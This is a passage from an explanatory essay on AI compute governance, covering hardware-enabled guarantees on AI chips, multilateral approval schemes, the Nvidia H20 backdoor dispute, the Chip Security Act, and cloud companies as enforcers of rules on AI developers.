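The sealed enclosure and small processor could enforce many rules besides locking a model's weights until a regulator approves them. Petrie and colleagues call the system a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Their report is the first of three that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned on the subject. All three date from April 2025.

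The small processor, which the designers call the *guarantee processor*, can sign receipts for the work the chip has done. Processors on different chips can combine their receipts into a short statement, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of calculations to train. A regulator could check the statement without seeing the model.

Even counting calculations takes some care, because chips that share results can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends back its result with a running total of 3,000. If A added that total to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne would avoid this by having each chip keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. For a million chips, that log would be about 30 megabytes, which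 is small compared with the data that AI chips normally exchange.

A processor that can check something can usually enforce a rule about it. It could halt a training run at a set size, require regular safety tests, or let a model run only with certain filters in place. But it can't detect how people use the results. If a model searches a hospital's network for weaknesses, the chip can't distinguish a user who wants to repair them from one who wants to exploit them.

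David Dalrymple, one of the designers, originally imagined chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules automatically, without reporting their location or activity to any authority. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least at first, because nobody can yet define a safe model precisely enough for a chip to detect one, and any new device may have flaws. Early versions would lose much of the promised privacy because they would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owned the chips and where they were.

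### Building a device that rivals can trust

A chip that enforces rules for several countries is useful only if none of them suspects another of secretly controlling it. Petrie and Aarne say the device must contain no hidden means of surveillance or control and no deliberate security flaw, and outsiders must be able to verify that it works as claimed. They want the guarantee processor's design to be open. This is easier than publishing the design of the whole AI chip because the processor is smaller and needn't contain the manufacturer's trade secrets.

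The designers also keep the tamper-detection mechanism separate from the guarantee processor. The mechanism can permanently disable a chip when someone breaks the seal, so a remote connection to it would let someone secretly disable chips, as buyers fear.

A factory could depart from a chip's published design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that inspectors pick one device in every thousand at random, test it thoroughly and compare its circuits with the published plans. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Checking five in every thousand would raise it to more than 99%. Both figures assume that inspectors could recognise a tampered device.

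Two rival blocs could also each supply part of the device. Every instruction would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc would build one of two nested enclosures. Neither could then cheat without getting past the other's part, and a third country could trust the device as long as it didn't think the two blocs were colluding. Aarne and Petrie hope the duplication would add only modestly to the cost, perhaps raising it from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

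But either bloc could disable the chip by making its own processor disagree. Three processors with a majority vote would prevent this, if the blocs could find a third supplier that both trusted. Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the protection for the other's chips. They think this might work for enclosures but not for processors, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to shut down the other's chips.

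### When the approvers disagree

The rules would need updating as AI changed. In Aarne and Petrie's simplest arrangement, a few major states or blocs act as *approvers*, and each must sign every update, so each has a veto. This makes it hard for one country to use the rules against another, but the rules can be only as strict as the most lenient approver will accept.

Each update would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using old rules indefinitely. If the approvers could not agree on the next update, the chips would need a default behavior once the last update expired.

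| If no new update is agreed | Main danger |
|---|---|
| All chips lock | One approver can hold the others to ransom |
| Any one approver can extend the old rules | An approver can secretly extend them for its own chips |
| A majority of approvers can extend them | Two of three approvers can join against the third |
| Chips fall back on a baseline ruleset | Nobody can reliably repair a flaw in the baseline |

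The second danger is that a state could secretly keep using old rules after agreeing to stricter ones. Suppose three states sign a stricter limit for training runs. One of them then privately signs an extension of the old rules and uses it in a data centre that the others don't know about. The others could request attestations of which rules its chips are running, but the state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit.

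A public log would make this kind of cheating harder. Chips could reject any update or extension without receipts from logs run by rival states, much as browsers reject certificates without receipts. The receipts could come with the update, so even an offline chip could check them. The other approvers would then see the extension in the log and could ask what it was for.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues for placing chip controls under a multilateral body somewhat like the IAEA. Gomes thinks that restricting public models drives people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, and that poorer countries need those models because few of them can train their own. He would rather let the models circulate and check how people run them. The body could require signatures from several regions, publish every decision to grant or refuse a licence, and set an expiry date for each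 licence it grants.

The comparison with the IAEA understates the power of a body that signs chip licences. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and can't switch off a reactor remotely. A chip-licensing body could stop a country's data centres by not signing new licences. Countries that import all their chips would have good reason to demand a baseline ruleset before they joined.

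### Whether states would keep such an agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs to test whether an agreement would last. Keeping it is worth 1 to each bloc. Breaking it first pays if

W × (1 − D) × P > 1

where *W* is the value of winning an AI race, *D* is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in disaster for both, and *P* is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins. Losing the race is worth nothing, the same as a disaster.

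If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and the chance of disaster is 10%, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the first mover has more than about a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, that threshold falls to about 56%, and even a short head start might be enough. Nobody knows these values, and two governments could estimate them very differently.

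The model does give a useful reason to prefer chips that only report over chips that enforce rules. If chips only report and one bloc cheats, the other can respond as soon as it finds out. If chips enforce the rules and one bloc secretly finds a way around them, the honest bloc's chips remain restricted, and it may need months to unlock them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. But if it collapsed, both sides would have many unrestricted chips and could immediately start a dangerous race.

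### What exists and what would take years

None of the flexHEG reports describes a finished product. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the first working version outside the chip companies would cost $10 million to $100 million. They estimate that adapting existing seals and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40. They think the most promising route for outsiders is to replace the network card that connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre, because the card already handles much of the traffic.

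Building the system into the chips themselves would take longer. The designers aimed for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, the change would be complete between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

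Ansari reviewed the published research and graded twenty mechanisms by how soon somebody could use them. The table shows some of them.

| Grade | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, suspending cloud accounts, export controls, inspecting data centres |
| Near-term | Checking a chip's location by software, attestation based on commercial chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
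| Needs research | Chip licences and off switches, flexHEG, attestation that withstands a hostile state |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are mainly in the bottom two rows. The grades are one researcher's judgement of other people's work, but they fit the designers' own estimates fairly well. Ansari also warns that governments may lose the chance to impose rules on chips. They can do so now because so few companies make the advanced ones, and China is spending heavily to change that.

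Chip controls could also weaken over time if training across distant computers improves. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected by ordinary internet links. Those models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can produce models that keep up with the leading ones. If it can, a developer could combine computing power from many places, including some with older chips that have no built-in controls.

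No device would withstand every attack, but Ansari thinks none has to, because even a government with an excellent laboratory could not open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about a flaw planted in the factory, which would affect a whole production run. For most attacks, it may be enough that tampering costs more than complying and leaves traces an inspector can find.

### Nvidia and the H20

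Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, reducing its performance to meet US export rules. In July 2025 the US government said it would allow sales to resume after a ban of about three months. The same month, the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location checks on advanced chips, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports. A bill to require such checks was already before Congress.

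On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and claims by American experts that remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, answered on 5 August in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not. He compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning that such controls create weaknesses for attackers to find.

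Within weeks of the statement, news agencies reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to stop work on it. Suspicion was probably not the only reason, because China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare was a convenient argument for that.

Like Anthropic with the Pentagon, Nvidia had trouble convincing a government that a switch it feared did not exist. Ruling out a switch is harder than confirming one, because the buyer has to examine everything rather than just see the switch work once. Beijing had little reason to trust Nvidia's denial because most of the chip's design was secret and Congress could later order the company to add a control. An open design that Chinese engineers could compare with chips picked at random would have been better evidence than any statement.

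Reber's argument is persuasive against a switch that is secret or that a single company controls, but less so against a published licensing system in which several states must sign and small users always keep a basic allowance. The H20 dispute suggests that such a system would have to be open from the start, because buyers who already suspect a hidden control are unlikely to accept a visible one from the same supplier.

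### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which helped cause the dispute, is close to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would have the Commerce Department set up location checks for advanced AI chips. Chipmakers would have to report credible information that their chips had reached prohibited users.

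The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the measure in November 2026 (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leading lawmakers to agree to keep it in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. In November the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign the bill almost regardless of what was in it, because he wants the military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

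The act would not create an off switch, so a chip in the wrong country would keep working, and officials would have to trace it and act against whoever had moved it. This limits how far officials could abuse the system. However, the act also tells the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, and a foreign buyer might reasonably wonder whether these will include a licence that Washington can refuse to renew.

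Chipmakers would have to detect missing chips, although they profit from the sales they would be checking. A company that found 10,000 chips missing would have to report a customer who might have been about to order more. The Commerce Department could reduce the temptation to overlook missing chips by running some of the location servers itself, so that it would not depend on the chipmaker to find them.

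Nvidia has already moved some way towards what the bill proposes. In November 2026 it said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If the contract states this requirement openly, it is not a hidden control. The requirement will still make Reber's denial less convincing in Beijing.

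### Cloud companies as enforcers

Most organisations that use advanced AI chips rent them from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that governments use this dependence. It suggests four jobs for cloud companies: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules.

A cloud company already knows which chips a customer uses, for how long, how they are connected and how much power they draw, because it needs this information for billing and maintenance. Researchers have built software that recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it on customers who were trying to disguise their work. A cloud company also can't normally tell what a model is learning without looking at the customer's code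 or data, which most contracts and many privacy laws restrict.

A cloud company has much more power to act against customers than to see what they are doing. It can suspend an account, reduce the number of chips a customer gets or refuse to run a particular model, and it routinely does such things when customers break its terms. If a developer refuses to obey a shutdown order, officials could therefore ask the cloud company instead. But a cloud company works with whole accounts and servers. It could cut off the model behind the hospitals' letters, but it probably couldn't remove the faulty feature and leave the scan sorting running.

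A customer can also divide its work among cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a public language model from 2022, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. If those jobs ran at different companies, none of them would see the whole training run. The companies could share their records, but they are competitors and the records would reveal their biggest customers. A regulator could instead collect each customer's totals and tell a company only when a customer had crossed a limit.

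President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress was considering in late 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of rented chips. Some Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries because they can't legally buy them. On 17 November the department said it would restrict chip shipments to countries where they do this, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. This would keep chips out of data centres before customers could rent them, but it would also deny chips to Malaysian hospitals that have nothing to do with China.

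The largest cloud companies have conflicts of interest in enforcing rules on AI developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three build their own models. If Amazon or Google cut off Anthropic, it would risk losing some of the billions that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing, as well as part of the value of its Anthropic shares.

The same company might be too quick to act against a developer it doesn't own. Amazon, whose report led to the June order, may have been sincere. But a small developer whose only supplier also sells a rival model has reason to worry, because moving to another cloud company could take weeks.

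A cloud company should have little discretion over whether to stop a major developer. It could act on its own against an attack in progress or a stolen model, but would have to explain itself to a regulator within a day. Otherwise it would have to wait for an order from a court or another authorised body. It couldn't be sued for obeying the order and would be fined for refusing. The order would have to list services that must keep running, so that a hospital wouldn't lose the software that sorts its scans just because the supplier shares an account with the target of the order.
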